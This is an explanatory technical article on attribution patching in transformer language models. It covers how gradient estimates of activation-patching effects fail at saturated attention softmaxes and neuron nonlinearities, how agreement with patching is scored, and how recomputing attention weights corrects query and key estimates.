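# Gradient-based attribution in transformers: approximation errors at attention nodes and neuron nodes

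## What gradient attribution estimates, and how it is scored

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates how much each internal part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, matters for a given output. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of turning them into algorithms a person can follow. The direct way to measure whether a part matters is activation patching, which replaces the part's value, reruns the model and checks how the output changes. This requires one rerun per part, and a large model can have billions of parts. AtP instead uses a gradient to approximate the results of all these reruns at once. The approximation is often good, but for some parts it is far too small, which makes a part that matters a great deal appear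 to have no effect.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. A transformer carries one vector per position, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each component computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

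Attention heads move information between positions. At position $t$, a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from the residual stream, each by a linear map, and then combines them:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $s_{tj}$ is the attention score between positions $t$ and $j$, $d$ is the length of the query vector, and $w_{tj}$ is the attention weight. The weights for each query sum to one. The vector $z_t$ is the head's output, which another linear map adds back into the residual stream. Queries and keys affect the output only through the weights, so they determine which positions a head reads from, while the values determine what information it takes from them. The sums stop at $t$ because these models never use later tokens to predict earlier ones.

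Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons each work at a single position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, called its pre-activation, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. This function is often GELU, which is nearly flat at zero for very negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. The result, called the post-activation, scales a fixed vector that the MLP layer adds to the stream. A normalization step rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer and before the logits.

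Most of this computation is linear, and a gradient handles linear operations without error. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which named the method, lists five exceptions: the attention softmax, the neurons' nonlinear function, the multiplication of values by attention weights, normalization, and the final softmax over the vocabulary. Any difference between a gradient estimate and a real rerun must come from one or more of these.

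### Patching one node

One prompt from the indirect object identification (IOI) task is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". This is the clean prompt, the one to explain. The contrast prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". A convenient score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model gets the clean prompt right and negative when it gets the contrast prompt right.

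A node is one activation at one token position, for example the output of a particular head at the final "to". To patch it, an analyst runs the model on the contrast prompt and stores the head's output there, then runs the clean prompt, overwrites the head's output with the stored value, and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference was 3 and is now 1, the patching effect is −2. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write this as

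$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{contrast}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the score, and "do" marks the overwriting. Their ranking of nodes uses the absolute value, so a node that hurts the right answer counts as much as one that helps it.

The two IOI prompts differ in a single token, so every node before that token is identical on both and has an effect of zero. Nanda patched the whole residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, one layer and one position at a time (in the opposite direction, clean values into the contrast run). In the early layers, the effect was at the differing token, the second "John" of the clean prompt. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

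The choice of score can change the results. An advantage of the logit difference is that it cancels effects that raise both names' logits equally, such as the prediction that a name should come next. It also equals the difference in log probability between the two names. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the negative log probability of the clean prompt's correct token, arguing that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer one picks, and several may be plausible. They add that the logit difference, being linear in the final logits, might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is. Nanda advises against plain probability because it is exponential in the logits, so a patch that recovers half of the log-probability difference can appear to have almost no effect.

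### From a patch to a gradient

Let $a$ be a node's activation on the clean prompt and $a' = a + \delta$ its activation on the contrast prompt. Let $F$ be the score as a function of that one activation, with the model otherwise running on the clean prompt. Patching measures $\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) = \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

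with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives at $a$ and $\Phi$ everything of higher order. Attribution patching keeps the first term:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla F(a)\cdot(a' - a)$$

This is the activation difference times the gradient, summed over entries if the node is a vector. The two dropped terms are the error, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyzes it in this form. $F$ contains the whole network downstream of the node, so a nonlinearity can contribute to the error whether it is right next to the node or many layers later.

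The gradient is taken in the run that receives the patch, which is the clean run when contrast activations are patched into it. Suppose the score is the square of a scalar activation that is 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the contrast prompt. Patching changes the score from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at the clean value is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The second-order term accounts for the other 4. The gradient at the contrast value is 6, which would give an estimate of 12. Nanda's write-up patches clean values into the contrast run and takes the gradient there, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. Both are legitimate, but they approximate different interventions, and code that combines the patch direction of one with the gradient of the other approximates neither well.

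Because the approximation is linear, the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head across the prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. This doesn't hold across layers, because the gradient at a layer-7 head already includes the head's effect through layer 8. Adding the estimates for a layer-7 head and a layer-8 head can therefore count the same influence twice.

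### Three passes for every node

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, works backwards from the score and produces the gradient for every intermediate activation. Attribution patching keeps these gradients, which training uses only to compute gradients for the model's parameters. The analyst runs the model forward on the clean prompt and on the contrast prompt, storing activations from both, and then runs one backward pass from the clean score. Each node then requires only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum over stored values.

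Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each node, because overwriting a different node changes everything downstream of it. Nanda calculates the difference for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. A 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position, so activation patching needs 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes, about 30,000 times less.

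Transformers have far more neurons than attention heads. Kramár and colleagues put the number of neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt, or about 2.6 million per position. At ten forward passes a second, patching each one separately would take about eight and a half years for a single pair of prompts.

These comparisons are a bit unfair to patching, as Nanda concedes, because a sensible analyst would first patch a head at all positions together and split up only the heads that matter. Kramár and colleagues tested several such ways to save compute on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched fixed blocks of nodes, nested blocks, and random subsets from which they inferred each node's contribution. Attribution patching found the nodes with the largest effects using less compute than any of these methods. They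 still recommend using it as a filter, ranking the nodes by estimated effect and then patching those at the top of the list, a step they call verification.

### Where the method came from

The formula is older than its use on language models. Kramár and colleagues trace it to work on pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting the parts that matter least, citing Figurnov and colleagues (2016), Molchanov and colleagues (2017) and Michel and colleagues (2019). Deleting a part means setting its activation to zero, so the difference $a' - a$ becomes $-a$ and the estimate becomes minus the activation times its gradient. Nanda's write-up includes a variant of this kind, which multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient and needs no contrast prompt.

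Nanda added the matched pair of prompts. The project began at Anthropic, with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume on the team, and he later published it in a personal capacity. Other papers date the write-up to 2022 or 2023. He presented the method as a flawed but fast way to generate hypotheses and tested it on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of the method, comparing it with exhaustive patching.

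### Agreement with patching, and the worth of patching

Analysts can check a gradient estimate for a given node by patching that node and comparing the estimate with the measured effect. Improving the gradient estimate does not help them decide whether the patching effect is the quantity they want.

Redundancy is the clearest case in which an accurate estimate can mislead. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either node A or node B carries the relevant information. Overwriting just one of them with its contrast value has no effect, because the other still suffices. An estimator that returned zero for both would be accurate, but an analyst who took zero to mean "unimportant" would discard the entire mechanism. If the model instead needs both nodes, overwriting either one has a large effect. Patching clean values into the contrast run reverses the pattern. Patching one node restores the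 answer if the model needs only one of them, but not if it needs both. Nanda describes patching clean values into the contrast run as a test of which activations are sufficient, and patching contrast values into the clean run as a test of which are necessary.

Some redundancy appears only after a component is removed. Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small is one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. When researchers zero it out, other heads in later layers change their behaviour and partly compensate. Patching measures the head's effect after this compensation. The gradient estimate can miss it because the compensation depends on nonlinear changes in attention. Nanda observed that the estimate then tends to rate the head as important even where patching would not. He was inclined to see this as a feature, but it is still an error in approximating patching, and he warns that the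 estimate may even have the wrong sign.

The prompt pair also limits what patching can find. A component that recognizes English text, or detects that the sentence needs a name, behaves the same way on both IOI prompts, so patching it has no effect even if the model needs it for the task. The score can be ambiguous too. In Nanda's example, one prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower, the other asks for the city of the Colosseum, and the score is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Patching from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt can raise that difference either by bringing in information about the Eiffel Tower or by disrupting the model's recognition of the Colosseum.

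Patching is still a reasonable standard for judging an approximation to it, but these caveats limit what a good match proves. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which proposes a way to reduce the approximation error, cautions that patching effects depend on the chosen intervention and score, and that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the model's behaviour.

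### Measures of agreement

Researchers compare estimates with patching effects in several ways, and the measures can disagree about which of two estimators is better.

A rank plot sets each node's rank by true effect against its rank by estimate. A perfect estimator puts every point on the diagonal. False negatives, which are nodes with a large effect but a small estimate, lie far to one side of it. The plot doesn't show how large the effects are. Kramár and colleagues drew this plot for attention nodes in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a contrast prompt about Beijing, and found many pronounced false negatives, especially among queries and keys.

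A rank correlation summarizes such a plot in one number. Kendall's τ is the share of node pairs that the estimate orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. For attribution patching on attention heads, Zhang and Wang report values from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and call the method a strong global ranking. That description seems generous at the lower end, since a τ of 0.35 means that about two-thirds of pairs are in the right order, compared with half for guessing.

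Pearson correlation uses the values themselves. For true effects $\Delta_i$ and estimates $\hat\Delta_i$, with bars for their means,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)(\hat\Delta_i - \bar{\hat\Delta})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat\Delta_i - \bar{\hat\Delta})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 whenever the estimates are an exact linear function of the effects with positive slope, so multiplying every estimate by the same positive constant doesn't change it. When most nodes have effects near zero, the few nodes with large effects determine the correlation almost entirely.

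Top-5 relative error, the main measure in Zhang and Wang's experiments, looks only at the five components with the largest true effects. It averages the absolute error over those five and divides by the range of the true effects:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} |\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i|}{\max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i}$$

A component with no effect adds nothing to this error measure, even if its estimate is huge. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, attribution patching's error ranged from 7% (Gemma-2-2B, on judging which year is later than another) to 69% (Pythia-410M, on completing facts). The error was between 15% and 22% on IOI in all five models tested, and at least 41% on factual completion. The gap between these two tasks may partly reflect their contrast prompts, because the IOI prompts swapped a name while the factual ones put a random token in the third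 position, which is a cruder change.

Zhang and colleagues measure errors over all components. Their main metric is the mean absolute error. They also report relative AP error, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects, and top-ten recall, which is the share of the ten nodes with the largest effects that also rank in the top ten by estimated effect. They find that a lower average error does not necessarily improve top-ten recall.

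The cost of verified recall, introduced by Kramár and colleagues, measures how much computation an estimator requires to find the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. Nodes are patched in order of estimated effect size until all $K$ have been patched. The metric counts the forward passes this takes, plus the computation needed to produce the estimates. A perfect ranking would need exactly $K$ patches. A false positive wastes only one forward pass, because patching the node reveals its true effect, but a false negative can force the analyst to patch a large part of the list. In Zhang and Wang's example from GPT-2 on IOI, head 11 of layer 4 ranks 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Confirming the seven most important heads therefore takes at least 27 patches.

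A toy example shows how far the measures can diverge. Of 1,000 nodes, five have effects of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the rest have none. Estimator A returns exactly half of every effect. Estimator B returns the exact effect of every node except the one whose effect is 8, for which it returns zero.

| Measure | A: every effect halved | B: one large node missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order | perfect | one node far out of place |
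| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Top-5 relative error | 30% | 16% |
| Relative AP error | 50% | 27% |
| Patches needed to confirm the two largest nodes | 2 | about 500 on average |

B estimates effect sizes more accurately than A on both error measures, but it gives the important node it misses the same score as 995 nodes with no effect. Locating that node means patching about half of those 995 on average, so A is better for finding the important nodes.

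Computing the cost of verified recall requires the true effect of every node, so the metric is useful for comparing methods on test cases, but in ordinary use nobody knows when the list has yielded the last large node. A single missed node can also dominate the metric, so Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a target of 90% of the top nodes instead of all of them. This showed that a small minority of nodes caused the remaining costs of their improved version of the method at full recall. To get one number per method, they divide its cost at each $K$ by the oracle's cost and take the geometric mean of these ratios with weight $1/K$, which gives the top ten nodes about as much weight as the next ninety.

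## Choosing the activation: neurons, queries, keys, values and head outputs

The false negatives that make verification computationally demanding are unevenly distributed across a model. Many are nodes whose value feeds directly into a strongly curved function. An analyst can avoid some of these errors without extra computation by taking the gradient at a different point in the same component.

Suppose a node $a$ feeds a function $f$, and let $G$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the output of $f$ on the clean prompt. For a patch that changes the node by $\delta$, attribution patching at $a$ gives

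$$G\, f'(a)\,\delta$$

while attribution patching one step later, at the output of $f$, gives

$$G\,\big(f(a+\delta) - f(a)\big).$$

If $f$ is linear, the two estimates are equal. If $f$ is curved, the estimate taken before $f$ has an extra error, because it extends the slope at the clean value across the whole patch. The choice of node therefore determines which nonlinear operation the gradient approximates first. That operation often matters most because it receives the full change. Later layers receive the change through a residual stream that also holds the outputs of many other components, so the change is usually a small part of their input.

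### Neurons before and after their nonlinear function

The node for a neuron can be either its pre-activation or its post-activation. The pre-activation is the input to GELU, which is nonlinear. The post-activation only scales a fixed vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which is a linear step.

GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −3 on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrast prompt. Patching then raises the neuron's output from about −0.004 to 1.954, a change of +1.96. With the pre-activation as the node, the gradient estimate multiplies the step of 5 by GELU's slope at −3, about −0.012. The result is −0.06, which has the wrong sign and is more than thirty times too small in magnitude. With the post-activation as the node, the analyst subtracts the two stored outputs and gets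 +1.96, so this step is exact.

GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, so its slope is negative for every input below about −0.75. The gradient estimate at this step therefore has the wrong sign for any neuron whose input is below that point on the clean prompt and positive on the contrast prompt. SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by the logistic sigmoid of $z$ and is common in newer models, also dips below zero, but its tail is less flat. For the same patch, SiLU's output changes by +1.90, while the gradient estimate is −0.44.

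Patching a neuron's pre-activation has the same effect as patching its post-activation, because applying GELU to the contrast pre-activation produces exactly the contrast post-activation. The choice between them therefore changes only the estimate of that effect, which is why Kramár and colleagues use post-activations in their neuron experiments.

This equivalence also makes it possible to isolate the error from a neuron's own GELU. On Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang report a median error of about 35% for pre-activation neurons and 6% for post-activation neurons. The true effects are the same, so the GELU step must account for most of the difference. A result on Pythia-410M also suggests that GELU contributes substantial error. For 128 pre-activation neurons in the last layer, the error was 33% with a raw logit as the score, even though only the final normalization lies between those neurons'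 outputs and the logits. Zhang and Wang argue that the dominant error generally comes from the network downstream of a node and not from the function next to it, but their results suggest that pre-activation neurons are an exception.

### Gated MLPs

Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream instead of one. One sum, the gate $g_i$, goes through a nonlinear function. The other, the up-projection $u_i$, does not. The neuron multiplies the results:

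$$h_i = f(g_i)\,u_i$$

Here $f$ is SiLU in Llama and Qwen (a design called SwiGLU) and GELU in Gemma (GeGLU). A linear map called the down-projection then turns the vector $h$ into the layer's output. The usual node is $h_i$, which corresponds to the post-activation in an ordinary MLP.

In a gated MLP, unlike an ordinary one, moving to an earlier node also changes the intervention. Suppose the gate goes from −3 to 2, the up-projection goes from 0.5 to 2, and $f$ is SiLU. Then $h_i$ rises from −0.07 to 3.52, a change of +3.59. Patching only the gate changes $h_i$ by +0.95, because the up-projection stays at 0.5. Patching only the up-projection changes it by −0.21. These changes sum to +0.74, and the remaining +2.86 appears only when both inputs change together. Adding the gradient estimates for the gate and the up-projection gives −0.43, which is not close to either +0.74 or +3.59.

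The activation to use for the neuron's effect is therefore $h_i$. Treating the gate as a separate node makes sense only for questions about the gate itself, and its estimate then has the same weakness as any pre-activation. The up-projection avoids this weakness because $h_i$ is linear in $u_i$ while the gate stays fixed. Zhang and Wang measured individual neurons only in models with ordinary GELU MLPs, so their error figures don't directly cover gated neurons.

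Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied neuron attribution to much larger models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They estimated the effect of every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects, replaced their activations with values from the contrast prompts, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

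This is good evidence that the selected neurons include some that matter, and that the estimates distinguish between kinds of task. It provides little evidence about false negatives, because a neuron with a large effect but a small estimate would not be in the top 0.1% and so would not be ablated.

Nodes can also be the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly zero values. A feature resembles a post-activation neuron because its value, taken after the autoencoder's nonlinear function, scales a fixed vector. Sparsity also reduces the number of nodes to check. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per position for a layer of 500 neurons. With so few, patching the active features one by one may be practical without a gradient.

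### Values and head outputs

Patching a value $v_j$ does not change the head's queries or keys, so the attention weights $w_{tj}$ keep their clean values. The head's output at position $t$ therefore changes by exactly $w_{tj}(v'_j - v_j)$, where $v'_j$ is the value on the contrast prompt. Because this change is linear in $v_j$, the gradient approximation is exact for this step at every later position that attends to $j$.

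The clean weights also determine how much a value can matter under this kind of patching. If every later position gives position $j$ a weight of 0.01, only a hundredth of any change in $v_j$ reaches the head's outputs. A small estimate for $v_j$ is therefore usually correct, even if the head attends strongly to position $j$ on the contrast prompt.

A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so the gradient is exact for this first step too. The stored contrast output is computed from the contrast queries, keys and values together, so it already includes any change in attention. The head's own softmax therefore adds no error to the estimate for its output.

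The IOI prompts show how these nodes complement each other. The heads that copy a name to the output attend from the final "to" back to the two names at the start. Those names come before the token that differs, so patching the heads' keys and values there has exactly zero effect. The query at the final position does change because, as Nanda describes it, it depends on which name the sentence repeats. Patching in the contrast query moves the heads' attention from "Mary" to "John", so their importance shows up only at their queries and outputs.

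With other prompt pairs, the keys or values may change while the query barely does. Kramár and colleagues include head outputs among their attention nodes partly because the output is still informative about the head in such cases. The output's estimate is also a quick check on the other estimates. If it is large while the estimates for the head's query, keys and values are all close to zero, the likely causes are a saturated softmax or an effect that needs several of those inputs to change at once.

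### Queries and keys

A query or key affects the output only through the attention weights, so the softmax comes first. A small change in the query at position $t$ changes each score $s_{tj}$ by some amount $ds_{tj}$. To first order, the head's output changes by

$$dz_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\,\big(ds_{tj} - \overline{ds}_t\big)\,v_j, \qquad \overline{ds}_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, ds_{tj}$$

The output moves towards the values whose scores rise by more than the weighted average. If one position has nearly all the weight, the average almost equals that position's change in score, so its term nearly vanishes. The other terms nearly vanish too, because their weights are tiny. *Echo* (2026), a paper on recalling earlier tokens without storing their keys and values, derives the same gradient in matrix form in an appendix and proves that saturated attention suppresses it.

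A key has a different reach. A query changes all the scores for one position, while a key changes one score for its own position and every later one. For each of these positions, the first-order change in the head's output is

$$dz_t = w_{tj}\,(v_j - z_t)\,ds_{tj}$$

This is close to zero when the weight is close to zero, because of the factor $w_{tj}$, and when the weight is close to one, because the head's output is then almost equal to $v_j$. The estimate for a key adds up contributions from many positions, so it can be accurate for some and far off for others.

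An example with two keys shows the size of the error. Let the score gap be the score of key 1 minus the score of key 2. The weight $w$ on key 1 is then the logistic sigmoid of the gap, with slope $w(1-w)$. Suppose a patch to the query lowers the gap from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878, so the head now attends mostly to key 2. The slope at a gap of 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop over a step of 8 is 0.020, about 44 times too small.

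The same sigmoid appears in longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, shifted by an amount that depends on the other scores.

### Flat at the start or flat at the end

The gradient uses only the slope at the clean value, so its error depends on whether the clean or the patched value lies in the flat region of the sigmoid. Suppose the gap rises from 0 to 8. The weight starts at 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. The predicted change is +2.0, which would take the weight to 2.5. The weight can't exceed 1, so the true change is only about +0.5. When the patched value lies in the flat region, the gradient overestimates the change, here by a factor of four.

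| Score gap | Weight on key 1 | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | 0.998 to 0.119 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.119 to 0.998 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.500 to 1.000 | +0.500 | +2.000 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.998 to 1.000 | +0.002 | +0.010 |

If a patch keeps a saturated weight saturated, as in the last row, the true change and the estimate are both tiny, and the analyst correctly ignores the node. The large underestimate occurs only when the patch moves the weight out of the flat region. Nanda guessed that attribution patching would do well when a weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and badly when a crucial weight starts very close to zero or one, and the arithmetic is consistent with his guess.

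The first two rows use the same pair of scores in opposite directions, yet one estimate is almost useless and the other is within 5% of the truth. An analyst can't simply choose the direction that starts from the steeper slope, because reversing the direction changes what the patch tests, from whether an activation is necessary to whether it is sufficient. It also moves every other nonlinear function in the model to a different starting point. On IOI, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse when they patched clean values into the contrast run, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

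Neurons show the same asymmetry. If the earlier pre-activation goes from 2 to −3 instead of from −3 to 2, the output falls by 1.96, but the gradient estimate predicts a fall of 5.4. The estimate was close to zero in the original direction and is nearly three times the true change in this one.

A single patch is enough to expose an overestimated node. An underestimated query is a worse error, because an analyst who stops after the first hundred patches may never test it, and those results won't show that it was missed. Overestimates also become a serious problem when there are many of them. If the analyst can run only a fixed number of patches, a long run of false positives can push an important node too far down the ranking to be tested.

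Kramár and colleagues' rank plot for Pythia-12B colours each query and key by the largest change in attention weight that patching it caused. Many of the false negatives had large changes, as saturation would predict. This is only a correlation, but recomputing the attention weights exactly reduced the number of false negatives, which is stronger evidence that saturation caused them.

Nanda's earlier results on IOI in GPT-2 Small look more favourable. He found attribution patching a good approximation for queries and keys as well as for values and head outputs. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but accurate estimates for queries and keys on one task don't guarantee accurate estimates on another.

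### Why stored attention weights are not enough

The fix for neurons was to subtract the outputs already stored from the two runs. Attention weights would also make good nodes, because a head's output is linear in them when the values are fixed. It would be convenient to estimate a query's effect by subtracting the clean attention weights from the contrast ones.

Stored attention weights can't give the effect of patching only the query. The weights depend on the query and on all the keys, and neither stored run combines the contrast query with the clean keys. Suppose the score gap between two keys is 6 on the clean prompt and 5 on the contrast prompt, because the query and the keys both change and their effects largely cancel. The stored weights on key 1 are then 0.998 and 0.993, so patching the query appears to have almost no effect. But the contrast query with the clean keys might give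 a gap of −2, and patching the query would then lower the weight by 0.878. The analyst has to compute the weights for this combination, as the QK fix does.

This problem doesn't arise for neurons because GELU takes a single input, so patching in the contrast pre-activation completely determines the neuron's output.

### Nonlinear layers further on

The rest of the network is nonlinear whichever node is chosen. After a head output or a post-activation neuron enters the residual stream, its effect still passes through normalization, later attention and MLP layers, and often a final softmax over the vocabulary.

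A later softmax can therefore cause a false negative at a node whose next step is linear. In GPT-2 Small, heads in layers 7 and 8 carry information about the repeated name to the final position of an IOI prompt, and the name-copying heads in later layers use that information in their queries. The output of a layer-7 head enters the residual stream through a linear map, but much of its effect depends on a later query and softmax. If the attention there is saturated, the softmax's small slope shrinks the estimate along this path, just as it does for the later query. The QK fix corrects the estimate for a patched query or key, but not for a patched head several layers earlier that influences that query.

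The final softmax affects the estimates for all nodes. If the score is the log probability of a token and the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the logits contains a factor of 0.01, and so does every node's estimate. This can make all the effects look much too small but changes their order less, whereas a saturated attention weight lowers the estimates for only some nodes. Using a logit difference as the score avoids the final softmax.

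Normalization usually causes the least approximation error of these steps for a single neuron or head, because one component normally changes the overall size of the residual stream very little. The approximation is less reliable when a patch replaces a large part of the stream.

### Coarser nodes

Analysts can also patch a whole attention layer, a whole MLP layer or the entire residual stream at one position. These nodes change more than a single head or neuron does, so a linear estimate based on the gradient at the clean value has to extrapolate further.

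Patching the stream can also change several inputs of a head at once. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while one entry of the corresponding value rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. The gradient estimate is only 1.0, the sum of 0.6 from changing the weight alone and 0.4 from changing the value alone. It misses the 1.2 that comes from both increasing together. This error occurs even if the estimate of each separate change is perfect.

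Nanda's results on GPT-2 Small fit this only in part. Attribution patching worked badly for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer but well for the other layer outputs, so size alone doesn't determine how accurate the approximation is. He suggests that the first MLP layer in this model works like an extension of the token embedding. The model has only about 50,000 possible tokens, and there is little reason to expect it to behave linearly between one token's embedding and another's.

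Kramár and colleagues tested only fine-grained nodes. They expect gradient methods to work better on neurons and heads than on whole layers, for which they suggest ordinary activation patching. This is often practical because a model has few layers. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP layer outputs, so patching each across all positions takes 24 forward passes. When every position in a long prompt needs a separate patch, they recommend patching several nodes at once, in blocks if there is one prompt pair and in random subsets if there are many.

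| Node | First nonlinearity after it | Expected error | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-activation neuron | The next normalization | Usually small | Use this as the default node for neurons |
| Pre-activation neuron | The neuron's own GELU or SiLU | Large when the neuron switches on or off, sometimes with the wrong sign | Use the post-activation, which has the same patching effect |
| Input to the down-projection in a gated MLP | The next normalization | Probably small, by analogy with post-activations | Use this as the default node for gated neurons |
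| Gate before its nonlinear function | SiLU or GELU | Like a pre-activation neuron | Use it only for questions about the gate |
| Value | The next normalization, since attention weights stay fixed | Usually small | Use the gradient estimate directly |
| Head output | The next normalization | Usually small | Include it to catch heads whose query or key estimates fail |
| Query or key | The head's own softmax | Far too small if attention starts saturated, too large if it only ends saturated | Apply the QK fix |
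| Whole layer output or residual stream | The next normalization, often with a large change | Varies, and can be large | Patch directly where the number of nodes allows |

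## Correcting queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights

The QK fix of Kramár and colleagues recomputes the attention weights for every patched query and key in the model, and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Neither stored run contains these weights, but computing them takes little extra work. The estimate is then exact for the head's own softmax, where saturation causes false negatives.

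### Recomputing the weights for a query

The correction for queries combines the contrast prompt's queries with three things from the clean run: the keys, the attention weights, and the gradient of the score with respect to each weight, $g_{tj} = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_{tj}$. For the query at position $t$ in one head, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Multiply the contrast query by each clean key up to position $t$, with the usual scaling, to get new attention scores.
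2. Apply the softmax to these scores to get new weights $\tilde w_{tj}$.
3. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by its gradient, and add up the products.

$$\hat\Delta_{q_t} = \sum_{j \le t} \big(\tilde w_{tj} - w_{tj}\big)\, g_{tj}$$

In the earlier example with two keys, patching the query moved the score gap from 6 to −2. The fix evaluates the softmax at −2, which gives the true changes in the weights, −0.878 for key 1 and +0.878 for key 2. If the gradient is 2 for the first weight and −1 for the second, the corrected estimate is −2.63, while plain attribution patching gives −0.06. If everything after the weights is linear, −2.63 is also the true patching effect.

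The sum above also equals $G_t \cdot (\tilde z_t - z_t)$, where $G_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output and $\tilde z_t$ is the output the head would produce from the contrast query and the clean keys and values. This is because a head's output is the weighted sum of its values, so $g_{tj} = G_t \cdot v_j$. The correction for a query is therefore attribution patching at the head's output, with a recomputed output in place of the one stored from the contrast run.

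### Recomputing the weights for a key

The key at position $j$ contributes one score to the softmax at its own position and one to the softmax at every later position. Patching it can change the attention weights at all of these positions. The corrected estimate adds up the results:

$$\hat\Delta_{k_j} = \sum_{t \ge j}\; \sum_{i \le t} \big(w^{(j)}_{ti} - w_{ti}\big)\, g_{ti}$$

Here $w^{(j)}_{ti}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$ when key $j$ has its contrast value and everything else feeding the softmax keeps its clean value.

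Calculating this directly takes a lot of compute. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, each key affects up to $T$ queries, and each query has up to $T$ weights, so the number of weights to compute grows as $T^3$. A 1,024-token prompt requires about 358 million per head.

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues reduce this to order $T^2$ by using the fact that a patched key changes only one score in each softmax. Let $w$ be the clean weight on that key for some query, and suppose the patch raises the key's score by $c$ (a negative $c$ lowers it). The softmax multiplies the key's exponential by $e^c$ and leaves the other exponentials alone. Dividing by the old sum of exponentials gives

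$$w' = \frac{w e^{c}}{1 - w + w e^{c}}, \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i}{1 - w + w e^{c}} \quad \text{for every other position } i.$$

For a clean weight of 0.9975 and a score change of −8, the denominator is about 0.0028 and the new weight is about 0.12, which matches the two-key example.

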